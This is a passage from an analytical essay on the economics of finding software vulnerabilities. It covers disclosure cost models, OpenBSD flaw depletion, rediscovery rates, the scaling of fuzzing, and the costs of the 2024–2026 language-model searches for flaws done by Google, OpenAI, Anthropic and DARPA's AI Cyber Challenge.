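Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, later summed up the dispute by asking whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair removes a noticeable share of what attackers could find if flaws are sparse, but makes no difference if they are dense. In a 2014 speech, Dan Geer, then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, proposed that the US government outbid everyone else for flaws and then publish them. This would work only if flaws were sparse, because otherwise the sellers would never run out of flaws to sell. Mozilla's 2026 claim that defects are finite is also on the sparse side, but a finite supply can still be far too large to use up, as Brian would have found.

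Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, had already looked for an answer in data for his May 2004 paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He reasoned that if people were using up the flaws in a program, they should find fewer new ones as it got older. He took his data from ICAT, NIST's public database of flaws, and began with one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. None of the four showed a clear decline.

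Next he sorted 1,391 flaws from many programs by when they entered the software. Of the groups introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. He also pooled all the flaws, which exaggerates the decline because a program released in 2000 could not yet have had a ten-year-old flaw. Even then, the supply halved only about every two and a half years (one passage of the paper has three and a half). The data were also compatible with no decline at all. Serious flaws, if anything, ran out more slowly than minor ones.

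Rescorla combined this with an argument about costs. Suppose that a researcher finds a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. If she reports it, attackers learn about it from the announcement and use it against everyone who is slow to install the fix, which causes damage *C_pub*. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless somebody else finds the flaw. Rescorla made the assumption most favourable to reporting, that this somebody is always an attacker, and gave the event a probability *p*. The attacker uses the flaw in secret for a while and causes damage *C_priv*. Then word gets out and the public damage follows anyway. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

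*p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub*

If the secret damage equals the public damage, *p* has to be more than 50 per cent for reporting to be worthwhile. When flaws are dense, *p* is close to zero, so reporting does more harm than good.

The argument has some force even if attackers eventually rediscover every flaw, because most people would rather suffer damage later than now. For the search for flaws to be worthwhile, a flaw that attackers find first has to cause at least 12 per cent more damage than one that researchers find first if the discount rate is 3 per cent a year, and 52 per cent more if it is 12 per cent. Rescorla thought even the lower threshold was too high, partly because he had seen a claim that attackers' secrets leaked after about a month.

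Rescorla argued that so much effort spent finding flaws should have produced a visible effect, and he suggested moving some of it into patching and recovery. He did not conclude that finding flaws was useless, and he exempted research into new kinds of flaw from his criticism. The cost argument depends heavily on slow repair. Rescorla noted that automatic updates would reduce *C_pub* and make reporting look better. If flaws became cheaper for everyone to find, *p* would rise, which would also favour reporting.

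### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD

The ICAT data were poor. Dates could be months out, and entries often listed only the recent versions affected by a flaw, even when older versions had it too. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, used better records from OpenBSD, a free operating system. They chose it partly because its developers had long put security first. If flaws did not run out there, they presumably would not run out in systems whose makers cared less about security. OpenBSD also keeps a public record of every change to its code, so they could trace each flaw back to the version that introduced it.

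Flaws did become scarcer in at least one system. Ozment and Schechter counted 140 flaws in it over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already present in the first version they studied, released in May 1998. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and by the end of the sixth year the decline was significant by the same trend test that Rescorla had used.

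But it took a long time. Half of the older flaws that people eventually found were still undiscovered 2.6 years after that first version's release. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and one fitted acceptably. It implied that people had found 67.6 per cent of the older flaws by November 2005, which would leave about 40. The developers had carried out an extensive security audit before the study began. New code had added another 53 known flaws.

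The study also could not measure how hard people were searching, so reports could have become rarer because the flaws were running out or because fewer people were interested. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have produced more fixes, or more known flaws may have drawn in more people. Either way, a count of fixes is hard to use as a measure of how many flaws remain.

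In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to cover 1998 to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They concluded that both programs become less vulnerable with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. A 22-year trend is harder to attribute to a temporary loss of interest.

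None of these counts can include flaws that people had no practical way of finding. Ozment and Schechter's estimate of about 40 missing flaws is extrapolated from what searchers found with the methods of 1998 to 2005. A better method might find others that the model could not predict, much as the first published attacks on the PIN processors led researchers to a series of further attacks. The OpenBSD result is therefore good evidence that patient repair can use up the flaws that current methods can find, but weak evidence about how secure a program will remain when the methods change.

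### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery is another way to judge the size of the supply. If people searching separately keep finding the same flaws, either few flaws are within reach or everyone is looking in the same places.

In June 2004 Thor Lancelot Simon objected to Rescorla's paper on a mailing list. In his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that needed more study.

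The following year Ozment published an early measurement of how often flaws are rediscovered, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit more than one finder, and Ozment used the finders' own reports, or wrote to them, to check whether they had worked independently. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7 per cent) had two or three independent finders. This is probably an undercount, because a second finder could get credit only while Microsoft was still preparing the patch, which usually took less than three months.

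Ozment also suggested reasons why searchers find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and the security-critical part of a product may be small. When someone discovers a new type of flaw, others look for more examples of it. A new type of target has the same effect. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in image-processing software. If he is right, searching is less random than Anderson and Rescorla assumed.

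Two larger studies appeared in 2017 and gave quite different rates. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report by Lillian Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, drew on a private stock of a little over 200 exploits for flaws that were secret when their owners acquired them. Earlier researchers had no such stock. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a company the report calls "Busby". Other people had found and disclosed only 0.87 per cent of the flaws in such a stock after 90 days, and 5.7 per cent after a year, according to CyberScoop (2017). Over the full 14 years the figure was 40 per cent.

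The flaws remained secret for 6.9 years on average. The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer. Ablon and Bogart found no pattern to which ones survived. Severe flaws and flaws in widely used programs lasted as long as others.

These lifetimes count against Rescorla's cost argument, because he assumed that an attacker's secret would leak after about a month. If attackers can use a flaw quietly for years, *C_priv* may be large, which would make reporting worthwhile at a lower *p*. However, a company that sells exploits has a strong incentive to keep its flaws secret, so they may last longer than those that criminals use against thousands of victims.

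Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead examined public records of more than 4,300 flaws reported to the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of these flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year, about three times RAND's rate.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts as a rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk on the RAND results, Ablon defines the collision rate as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. A rediscovery that a rival company or a foreign spy agency keeps secret does not count. Herr and his co-authors counted repeat reports of the same flaw to the software's maker, whether or not anyone had ever planned to use the flaw in an attack.

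The flaws also differed. Specialists had considered Busby's flaws worth an exploit, and a specialist who wants an exploit to last has reason to prefer flaws that others will miss. Public bug records include many easy flaws in popular programs, where people compete for the same rewards with similar tools. So RAND's rate is probably too low for a typical flaw, and the higher rate is probably too high for one that an attacker has chosen to hoard. Herr, Ablon and colleagues also pointed out on a conference panel in 2017 that the rate changes with the length of the period measured. For instance, Ozment's 7.7 per cent mostly covers a few months, so it is not comparable with a yearly figure.

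These rates mattered to governments that keep flaws for their own use. In 2001, Anderson had described the temptation to keep a flaw secret. An official who reports a Windows flaw protects 250 million Americans, but if he keeps quiet, his agency can spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and he gets credit for the successes. The US government decides such cases through an internal review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even officials reviewing them in good faith would seldom disclose them. If an agency held 100 secret flaws, outsiders would find about six of them in a year at RAND's rate, and 15 to 20 at the rate from the public records.

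The rates also give a rough idea of where Brian might have stood in 2017. In Anderson's example, he had a 1 per cent chance of finding a given flaw within a year. If the chance was 5.7 per cent instead, and discovery then became cheaper for both sides, the same arithmetic shows that the attacker's stock of flaws unknown to Brian would grow to at most seven times its original size. It would return to its original size when discovery was about 75 times cheaper. At 20 per cent, the stock would grow to at most twice its original size and return to it when discovery was about 12 times cheaper.

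Both turning points come at factors much smaller than the 650 in Anderson's example, but they still assume that every flaw Brian finds is repaired. If vendors and users repair only half of them, the attacker has about 39 times as many usable flaws as before at the lower rate's turning point, or seven times as many at the higher rate's. The calculation also assumes that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is a defender and that all flaws are equally hard to find. Its rates come from people searching with the tools of 2017, and searchers who rely on the same few language models may find the same flaws more often.

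## How fuzzing made discovery cheaper and the standard survived, 2010 to 2024

Fuzzing had already made flaws in vendors' software much easier to find before language models arrived. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes it as running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, some of them malformed. Fuzzing doesn't require understanding the program, and attackers can do it as easily as defenders. If easy discovery alone were enough to defeat the "secure enough" standard, fuzzing should have defeated it.

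### How a fuzzer searches

The simplest fuzzers change a sample file at random and watch for a crash, but they get stuck easily. Suppose an image viewer rejects every file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. A fuzzer that has to guess all four at once has one chance in about 4.3 billion on each try.

Coverage-guided fuzzers get past such checks by keeping track of partial progress. A developer first builds the program with extra code that records which branches each input takes, a branch being a point where the program chooses between two paths. The fuzzer then repeats a short loop:

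1. Pick a file from a collection, which usually starts with a few ordinary samples.
2. Change some of its bytes at random and run the program on the result.
3. If the program crashes, save the file, because the crash may come from a vulnerability.
4. If the file reached a branch that no earlier file had reached, add it to the collection. Otherwise throw it away.

If the picture program checks its four bytes one at a time, a file with the correct first byte makes the program run a new branch. The fuzzer keeps that file and makes further changes to it. As long as the fuzzer is changing the right byte, each byte takes about 256 guesses, so all four take about 1,000.

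AFL, written by Michal Zalewski, and Google's LibFuzzer made this method popular. Google has run fuzzers continuously on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. By 2020 the fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects, according to *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020). OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for security-critical open-source software, covered 1,326 programs at the time.

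These counts include bugs that no attacker could use. Böhme and Falk write that developers fix the bugs that fuzzers report, but they give no repair rate. They also noticed that many OSS-Fuzz projects had collections of test files so thorough that a new run stopped making progress almost at once. In those programs, developers had already found nearly everything that fuzzing could find with little effort.

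### What the next flaw costs

A vendor in that position can buy more machines. To find out how much this would help, Böhme and Falk fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, and AFL for up to three months on six more.

They simulated larger fleets instead of renting them, by dividing the times recorded in their runs, so "64 machines" means one machine working 64 times as fast. This assumes that the machines share every useful file instantly, which makes large fleets look more effective than they are. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their files did not scale much better than 32 fuzzers of the simplest kind.

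More machines find the same flaws proportionally faster. With 512 machines, the time to make the same 166 OSS-Fuzz runs crash fell from almost six hours to less than a minute, although this follows directly from how Böhme and Falk scaled the times. But each doubling of the machines added only about as many new flaws as the previous doubling, so a steady supply of new flaws required exponentially more machines. Even this was sometimes too optimistic, since on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

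The explanation starts with a single flaw. If a random input triggers it with probability *p*, the chance of having found it after *n* inputs is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

This is close to zero while *n* is far below *1/p* and close to one when *n* is far above it. So at any point the fuzzer has found most of the flaws below a certain difficulty and almost none of the harder ones. Suppose that difficulty is spread over many orders of magnitude, so that as many flaws take between one and two billion inputs to find as take between one and two million. The fuzzer then finds the same number of new flaws each time *n* doubles, and the total found grows as *K* ln *n*.

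Ross Anderson's theory implies the same growth, because discoveries that arrive at a rate of *K/t* add up to *K* ln *t*. This pattern does not hold if all flaws are equally hard to find, as in his story of Paddy and Brian, or if only one flaw is left.

### The defender who scans first

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs its fuzzer on 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more, and that an attacker with 5 million machines would have about a 15 per cent chance or less of finding one.

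The 15 per cent looks too low. If a hundredfold increase in machines yields five flaws, a doubling should yield about 0.75. Fifteen per cent is the share of a hundredfold step that a doubling covers (log 2 / log 100), so the calculation seems to leave out the five flaws. The attacker also starts a fresh random search instead of continuing Google's, and may hit flaws that Google missed by bad luck. An attacker who runs *m* times as many inputs as the defender should expect to find

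*K* ln(1 + *m*)

flaws that the defender missed. In the example, *K* is about 1.1, which gives these figures:

| Attacker's machines compared with the defender's | Flaws he can expect to find that the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| The same number | 0.75 |
| Twice as many | 1.2 |
| 100 times as many | 5 |

A defender who scans first therefore leaves very little for attackers with much smaller budgets, as long as users install the fixes. She gets much less protection against a government with the same budget. Both conclusions assume that the attacker has no better fuzzer. Practitioners who commented on the paper pointed out that a better way of changing inputs can cut the cost of finding a flaw by orders of magnitude, which no realistic number of extra machines could match.

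How long should the defender scan? Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* treats this as a question of return on investment. It compares the cost of running the fuzzer and handling its reports with the cost of responding later to flaws that fuzzing would have prevented. Combining this idea with the *K* ln *n* pattern gives a result that neither source states. Let *c* be the cost of one input and *g* the vendor's net saving from finding a flaw early. The *n*th input finds *K/n* flaws on average, so the vendor should stop when *gK/n* falls to *c*, which happens at

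*n = gK/c*

Now let *W* be what a flaw is worth to an attacker after he has paid to build the exploit. His first input also finds about *K/n* flaws that the vendor missed, so searching pays only if *WK/n > c*. Putting in the vendor's choice of *n* reduces this to

*W > g*

The rule gives the same protection whatever searching costs. If the cost falls a hundredfold for everyone, a vendor who follows the rule searches a hundred times as long, and the attacker is no better off than before.

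The result depends on both sides using the same tool at the same price and on every fix being installed. It also shows that software remains exposed when the people responsible for it search too little. A vendor counts only its own savings in *g*, so a flaw that would cost it $20,000 to deal with later may be worth $500,000 to a spy, and searching then pays for the spy at any price. A volunteer project with no fuzzing budget does not search at all. But anything that makes exploits harder to build lowers *W*, and phone and browser makers worked hard on that during these years.

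### Why exploits stayed expensive

In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, and up to $5 million for Android, $3.5 million for Safari and $3 million for Chrome. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) takes these figures from a TechCrunch report, according to which prices had multiplied as the big vendors hardened their products. People in the trade told TechCrunch that exploits had become more complex and took longer to build. Offers stayed high after 2024, and Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, mentions brokers paying up to $9 million for an exploit that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by its owner.

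A fuzzer delivers a file that crashes a program. To turn that file into such a product, somebody has to work out whether the crash gives an attacker any useful control, turn that control into a reliable exploit, and make it work on a fully protected phone that belongs to someone else. Pesoli and colleagues argue that this extra work explains why top-end exploits stayed expensive after fuzzing matured.

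Vendors made flaws harder to exploit. For example, Mozilla explains that Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, so an attacker needs one flaw in the code that displays a page and another in the sandbox. Other protections, known as mitigations, leave the flaw in place but block common ways of exploiting it.

Chaining flaws also makes an attack more fragile, because one repair can break the whole chain. At RAND's rate, a secret flaw has a 5.7 per cent chance of becoming public within a year. If three flaws in a chain each carry that risk independently, the chance that at least one becomes public within a year is about 16 per cent. Chains are also less reliable: if each of three steps works four times out of five, the whole chain works about half the time.

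Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of the errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, the kind fuzzers are good at exposing. They took effect more slowly because vendors had so much old code. Mozilla adopted Rust early but says it could not stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust prevents only certain, though very common, classes of flaw.

However, broker offers are weak evidence of what exploits cost to make. They are advertised prices, and they also depend on how many governments want to buy and how much they will pay for exclusive use. Rising demand could have pushed them up even if exploits had become no harder to make. People in the trade cite hardening as a cause, but sellers have an interest in describing their work as difficult.

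The prices also apply only to the best-defended products, and an intruder who can log in with a stolen password has no reason to buy a $3 million browser exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security firm Mandiant on how intruders got in. In the cases where investigators could identify the method, 33 per cent of intruders exploited a flaw, 16 per cent used stolen credentials and 14 per cent used phishing emails.

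### When both sides invest more

Fuzzing gave both sides more searching for their money. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied this kind of change in general. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, write the attacker's expected success as a function *F(A, D)* of his investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*. They then hold the ratio between the two fixed, so that the defender always invests *R* times as much as the attacker, and watch how

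*F(D/R, D)*

changes as *D* grows. Earlier writers had often described the balance as a single ratio, such as $3 of attack to overcome $1 of defence. That definition implies that doubling both budgets changes nothing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare defence to a wall along a border. A wall that covers half of the border is of little use because an invader can walk around it, so one that covers all of it is far more than twice as good. In their model of attacks through undiscovered flaws, when attacker and defender both spend more, the attacker benefits at first because he can find gaps that the defender has not yet covered. Beyond some level of investment, the defender benefits because he begins to cover everything. They call the first effect gap exploitation and the second defensive saturation.

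The Paddy and Brian curve has this shape when the vendor repairs everything, since Paddy's stock rises to 37 flaws and then shrinks towards zero. Böhme and Falk's pattern does not produce this shape, because in *K* ln(1 + *m*) the attacker's expected finds depend only on the ratio of the two budgets. Multiplying both budgets by a hundred therefore helps neither side. The defender finds more flaws, but in this pattern harder ones always remain. Saturation would occur only where the hardest flaws could be found.

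So Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic second phase depends on how the difficulty of flaws is distributed. The exhausted OSS-Fuzz collections suggest that some vendors reached this phase for the flaws their fuzzers could find in a reasonable time. Saturation in the model also applies to flaws the defender has not discovered, whereas many real attacks use flaws that the vendor has fixed but the victim has not patched.

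### Speed, creativity and slow patches

Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), modelled both discovery and patching. Like Anderson, Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, assume that discoveries become rarer as a search goes on, but they let the speed of the decline vary. If *t* is the number of weeks spent searching, the number of flaws found per week is

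*R = C · t^(−α)*

*C* is roughly the initial rate, and α measures how quickly that rate falls. If α is greater than 1, the searcher eventually finds nearly everything the method can find. If α is less than 1, the total found grows without limit.

Lohn and Jackson's technical companion paper (2022) takes its figures for fuzzing from an older, simpler type of fuzzer and its human figures from bug bounty programmes. It also imagines two AI systems, one that works ten times as fast as the humans and one whose α is ten times smaller. The totals below follow from these parameters, reading "ten times as fast" as doing ten weeks' work in one:

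| Searcher | *C* | α | Flaws after one year | Flaws after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 85.5 | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| Group of humans | 6 | 0.4 | 107 | 426 |
| AI, ten times as fast | 6 | 0.4 | 426 | about 1,700 |
| AI, more creative | 6 | 0.04 | 277 | about 2,530 |

The fuzzer starts much faster, but the humans overtake its weekly rate in less than three weeks. Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster tools help defenders, who can find and fix more flaws before releasing the software. More creative tools may do harm, because they keep finding flaws for years after release, when defenders must patch each one before attackers exploit it. They therefore recommend making tools faster rather than more creative.

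The inputs are rough. The fuzzer's *C* is based on one program, the video software FFmpeg, and on the assumption that every distinct bug is a vulnerability. Its α of 3 is also hard to reconcile with the pattern Böhme and Falk found, which corresponds to an α of 1. Discoveries apparently decline more slowly with coverage-guided fuzzers than with simple ones, though for three of the six programs that Böhme and Falk tested with AFL, discoveries declined faster than an α of 1 would imply.

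A stronger objection to the recommendation is that a creative tool only finds flaws the software already has. If attackers build one anyway, a vendor that has held back will learn about its own flaws after they do. Lohn and Jackson's worry is justified mainly to the extent that patches are slow, which their second model examines.

That model follows a flaw after its public announcement. In the records they used, about 80 per cent of flaws had a patch by that day, and about half had an exploit within 50 days. Installation took longer. For a typical flaw, only half of the affected machines had the patch after 100 days. Lohn and Jackson then changed one delay at a time and calculated how many machines would be unpatched at a time when attackers had a working exploit:

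| Change | Exposed machines after 100 days, compared with no change |
|---|---|
| Users install patches five times as fast | About one-fifth as many |
| Vendors write patches instantly | About 20% fewer |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% more |
| Both write instantly | 30% more |

For the first row, the paper reports a decrease of "400 percent", which is impossible. It presumably means that exposure would be 400 per cent higher without the faster installation. The figures for instant exploits apply to flaws that had no patch on the day they were announced.

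If attackers automate writing exploits as well as vendors automate writing patches, attackers gain, because users still take months to install the patches. For example, Apache had a patch available when it announced Log4Shell, a flaw in its very widely used logging component, on 9 December 2021, 15 days after a researcher had reported it. Four months later, there were still vulnerable systems all over the internet.

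### How far the comparison with language models goes

The history of fuzzing is good evidence that flaws can become much easier to find without the best-defended products becoming easy to attack. It is weaker evidence that easier discovery was harmless in itself, because sandboxes, mitigations and automatic updates spread during the same years, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The standard survived even though attacks continued, with Google counting 78 exploited zero-days in 2024.

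Fuzzers also made only part of the search easier. They detect a flaw when the program crashes or a built-in check fails, but a program can show one customer another customer's bank statement while running normally. Some code is also hard to fuzz, which Mozilla says left its coverage uneven. Elite researchers kept finding flaws that fuzzers had missed, largely by reasoning through the source code. That work was slow and relied on a few experts, so the difficulty of finding these flaws still protected Firefox. A language model that reads code well removes that protection, and in Lohn and Jackson's terms it may lower α as well as raise *C*.

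The largest users of fuzzing were unusually well placed to benefit from it. According to a talk notice from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, Google and Microsoft operate the two largest continuous fuzzing platforms. Such companies own much of the code they test, employ people to repair it and can send updates straight to users. Few attackers could match Google's 25,000 machines, so most were near the top of the table for *K* ln(1 + *m*), where the defender has left almost nothing to find. Today, attackers may be able to spend more on searching a small open-source project's code than the project can.

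Fuzzers and language models may differ most in what happens after discovery. A fuzzer that found a crash left the attacker with nearly all the work of building an exploit, so *X* in the cost inequality stayed high while *D* fell. If a language model can do that work too, *W* rises, and searching can become profitable for attackers even after the vendor has searched for as long as was worthwhile for the vendor.

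## What language models did to the cost of finding a flaw, 2024 to 2026

Language models can look for flaws that fuzzers miss, because they can read a program's code and work out how one part affects another. A Google team showed this in 2024 on SQLite, a widely used database program that developers had already fuzzed for years. The team used an AI agent called Big Sleep, a language model that runs tools such as a debugger and decides what to try next.

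Google's team gave its Big Sleep agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that nobody had fixed. This is easier than an open-ended search, because a repaired flaw often has a similar one nearby. The agent guessed where an error might be, wrote a test and revised it until the program crashed. The team reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release (Google Project Zero, 2024).

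The team then tried to find the flaw again with AFL and failed after 150 hours of processor time. This doesn't prove that fuzzing couldn't have found it, because AFL is poorly suited to text formats like SQL, and Google's own fuzzing service had tested SQLite without the extension that contained the flaw. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. They didn't say what the search cost.

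### From single flaws to thousands

The first search with a published price was much simpler. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan was examining ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and used a flaw he had found by hand to test OpenAI's o3 model. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, describes giving the model about 3,300 lines of code 100 times and asking for one type of memory error. It found the known flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. (His counts add up to 102.)

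Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines of code, again 100 times. It found the known flaw only once, but another report described a similar flaw that he had not known about. From that report, he also realised that his proposed fix for the first flaw was incomplete. According to IBM, the 100 runs cost about $116, or $1.16 each. Heelan had already chosen the component, the code and the type of error, and he knew ksmbd well enough to recognise the good report among roughly 50 bad ones.

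Later that year DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 tasks built from real open-source software. Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzing. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of them and patched 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The software's maintainers had found and patched one of the 18 in parallel.

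Because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were, the 54 is among the best-checked figures from these years. It is less clear how much of that result required a language model. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same tasks and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, though they gave it the right entry points, which the competing systems had to choose for themselves. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow complicated rules to reach the flawed code.

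The finalists found many of the flaws that the fuzzer missed. They also missed some that it found, partly because the second- and third-place systems stopped working midway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

In 2026 the counts became much larger, and outsiders could check less of the evidence behind them. Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, according to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing*. In the same period the security firm AISLE found 12 flaws in OpenSSL, one of them dating from 1998. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the model found thousands of candidate flaws in major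 operating systems and browsers. Mozilla alone later credited it with finding 271 bugs in one Firefox release.

One of the long-lived flaws that Anthropic presented was in OpenBSD. Ozment and Schechter had estimated how many flaws remained there, but their estimate could not account for a new way of finding them, such as language models. However, Pesoli and colleagues warn against treating a flaw's age as a measure of its importance. An old flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach, and a private exploit maker may have known about it for years.

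In June 2026 the start-up depthfirst ran an agent over the 1.5 million lines of FFmpeg, the video software that Lohn and Jackson had used for their fuzzing figures. Depthfirst reported 21 previously unknown flaws, some dating from 2003, for about $1,000 of computing, according to AI Central. In a separate search, AISLE also reports finding 21 security issues in FFmpeg, six of them with new CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known flaws. The two firms did not necessarily find the same flaws.

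Better evidence of rediscovery came in August, when the security firm Calif found two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server. The flaws were in the core of PHP, the language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than Mythos Preview. AI Central reports that Wiz Research independently found the same flaws days later with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. One case can't establish a new rediscovery rate to set beside RAND's 5.7 per cent a year, but it shows that separate teams using different companies' models can find the same flaws within days of each other. An attacker with a similar model might have found them too.

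The largest figure comes from Project Glasswing, which found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. The editorial doesn't say who verified them, or how. It also says that a Microsoft tool tested on the Linux kernel took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw.

### What the prices cover

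These searches are hard to compare because each published cost covers something different. The figures in the last column of this table come from simple division, except the one for Mythos Preview.

| Search | Result | Published cost | What the cost covers | Cost divided by flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Linux, 2025 | 1 new flaw | $116 | 100 model runs | $116 |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | 54 planted and 18 real flaws | $359,000 | Computing and models for seven teams, including patching | About $5,000 |
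| Mythos Preview, 2026 | "Several dozen" findings | Under $20,000 | 1,000 runs | Under $417–833 |
| depthfirst on FFmpeg, 2026 | 21 flaws | About $1,000 | Computing | About $48 |
| Microsoft on Linux, 2026 | Not given | $3.60 | Checking one suspicion | Unknown |

The Mythos Preview search cost less than $20,000 for 1,000 runs and produced "several dozen" findings. Pesoli and colleagues read "several dozen" as 24 to 48, which gives an upper limit of $417 to $833 for each reported finding. A confirmed security flaw could cost more, because some of the findings may be duplicates or harmless. People often summed up the search as a "$20,000 bug", though that money paid for all the findings. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but this leaves out the other 999 runs, and Anthropic could not have known beforehand which run would succeed.

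DARPA publicised a cost of about $152 per task, which is not the cost per flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that it is the cost of one success, which could be an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's report or a bundle of these. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. Dividing the total spending by the 72 distinct flaws gives about $5,000 each. That is probably too high for one team working alone, because the seven teams duplicated much of the work and the spending also covered patches.

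None of the totals includes the time people spent checking results, which can cost far more than the model. In their study of the competition, Zhang and colleagues had two coding agents write patches for the planted flaws. The agents used about $341 worth of model time, but checking by hand whether the patches were correct took two person-weeks.

### Cheap candidates, expensive findings

Pesoli and colleagues put this checking into a cost model. A candidate is a report from a model that a flaw may exist. The cost of a confirmed finding is

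*(generation + validation) / (candidates × share confirmed)*

Generation is what the model runs and tools cost, and validation is what it costs to reproduce the candidates and weed out false reports and duplicates. Let *g* be the cost of generating one candidate, *h* the cost of checking it, and *π* the share that turn out to be real. The formula then becomes

*(g + h) / π*

Even if generation were free, a finding would still cost *h/π*. With invented figures, suppose that an expert costs $150 an hour and needs an hour for each candidate:

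| Invented campaign | Candidates | Generation | Validation | Share confirmed | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 1,000 | $1,000 | $150,000 | 2% | $7,550 |
| Free model | 1,000 | $0 | $150,000 | 2% | $7,500 |
| Expensive, more accurate model | 100 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 20% | $1,250 |
| Cheap model with automatic checks | 1,000 | $1,000 | $9,600 | 2% | $530 |

Each campaign finds 20 real flaws. The cheap model generates a candidate for $1, but each finding costs $7,550 in total. Making the model free would save only $50 per finding. The expensive model costs 100 times as much per candidate, but each finding costs about a sixth as much because people waste less time on false reports. In the last row, a machine checks every candidate for $3.60 and passes 40 of them to the expert, half of which are real. This assumes the machine never rejects a real flaw.

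Microsoft's $3.60 therefore belongs in *h*. If one suspicion in 50 were real, checking them at $3.60 each would cost $180 per confirmed flaw, plus the cost of generating the suspicions.

The same calculation applies to Heelan's search. Pesoli and colleagues assume, for a different campaign, that an expert spends half an hour to two hours on each report and costs $100 to $250 an hour. At those rates, reviewing 50 false reports would cost $2,500 to $25,000, compared with $116 for running the model. Heelan probably needed much less time, since he had been studying the same code for weeks or more, but a maintainer who received the reports without warning wouldn't have that advantage.

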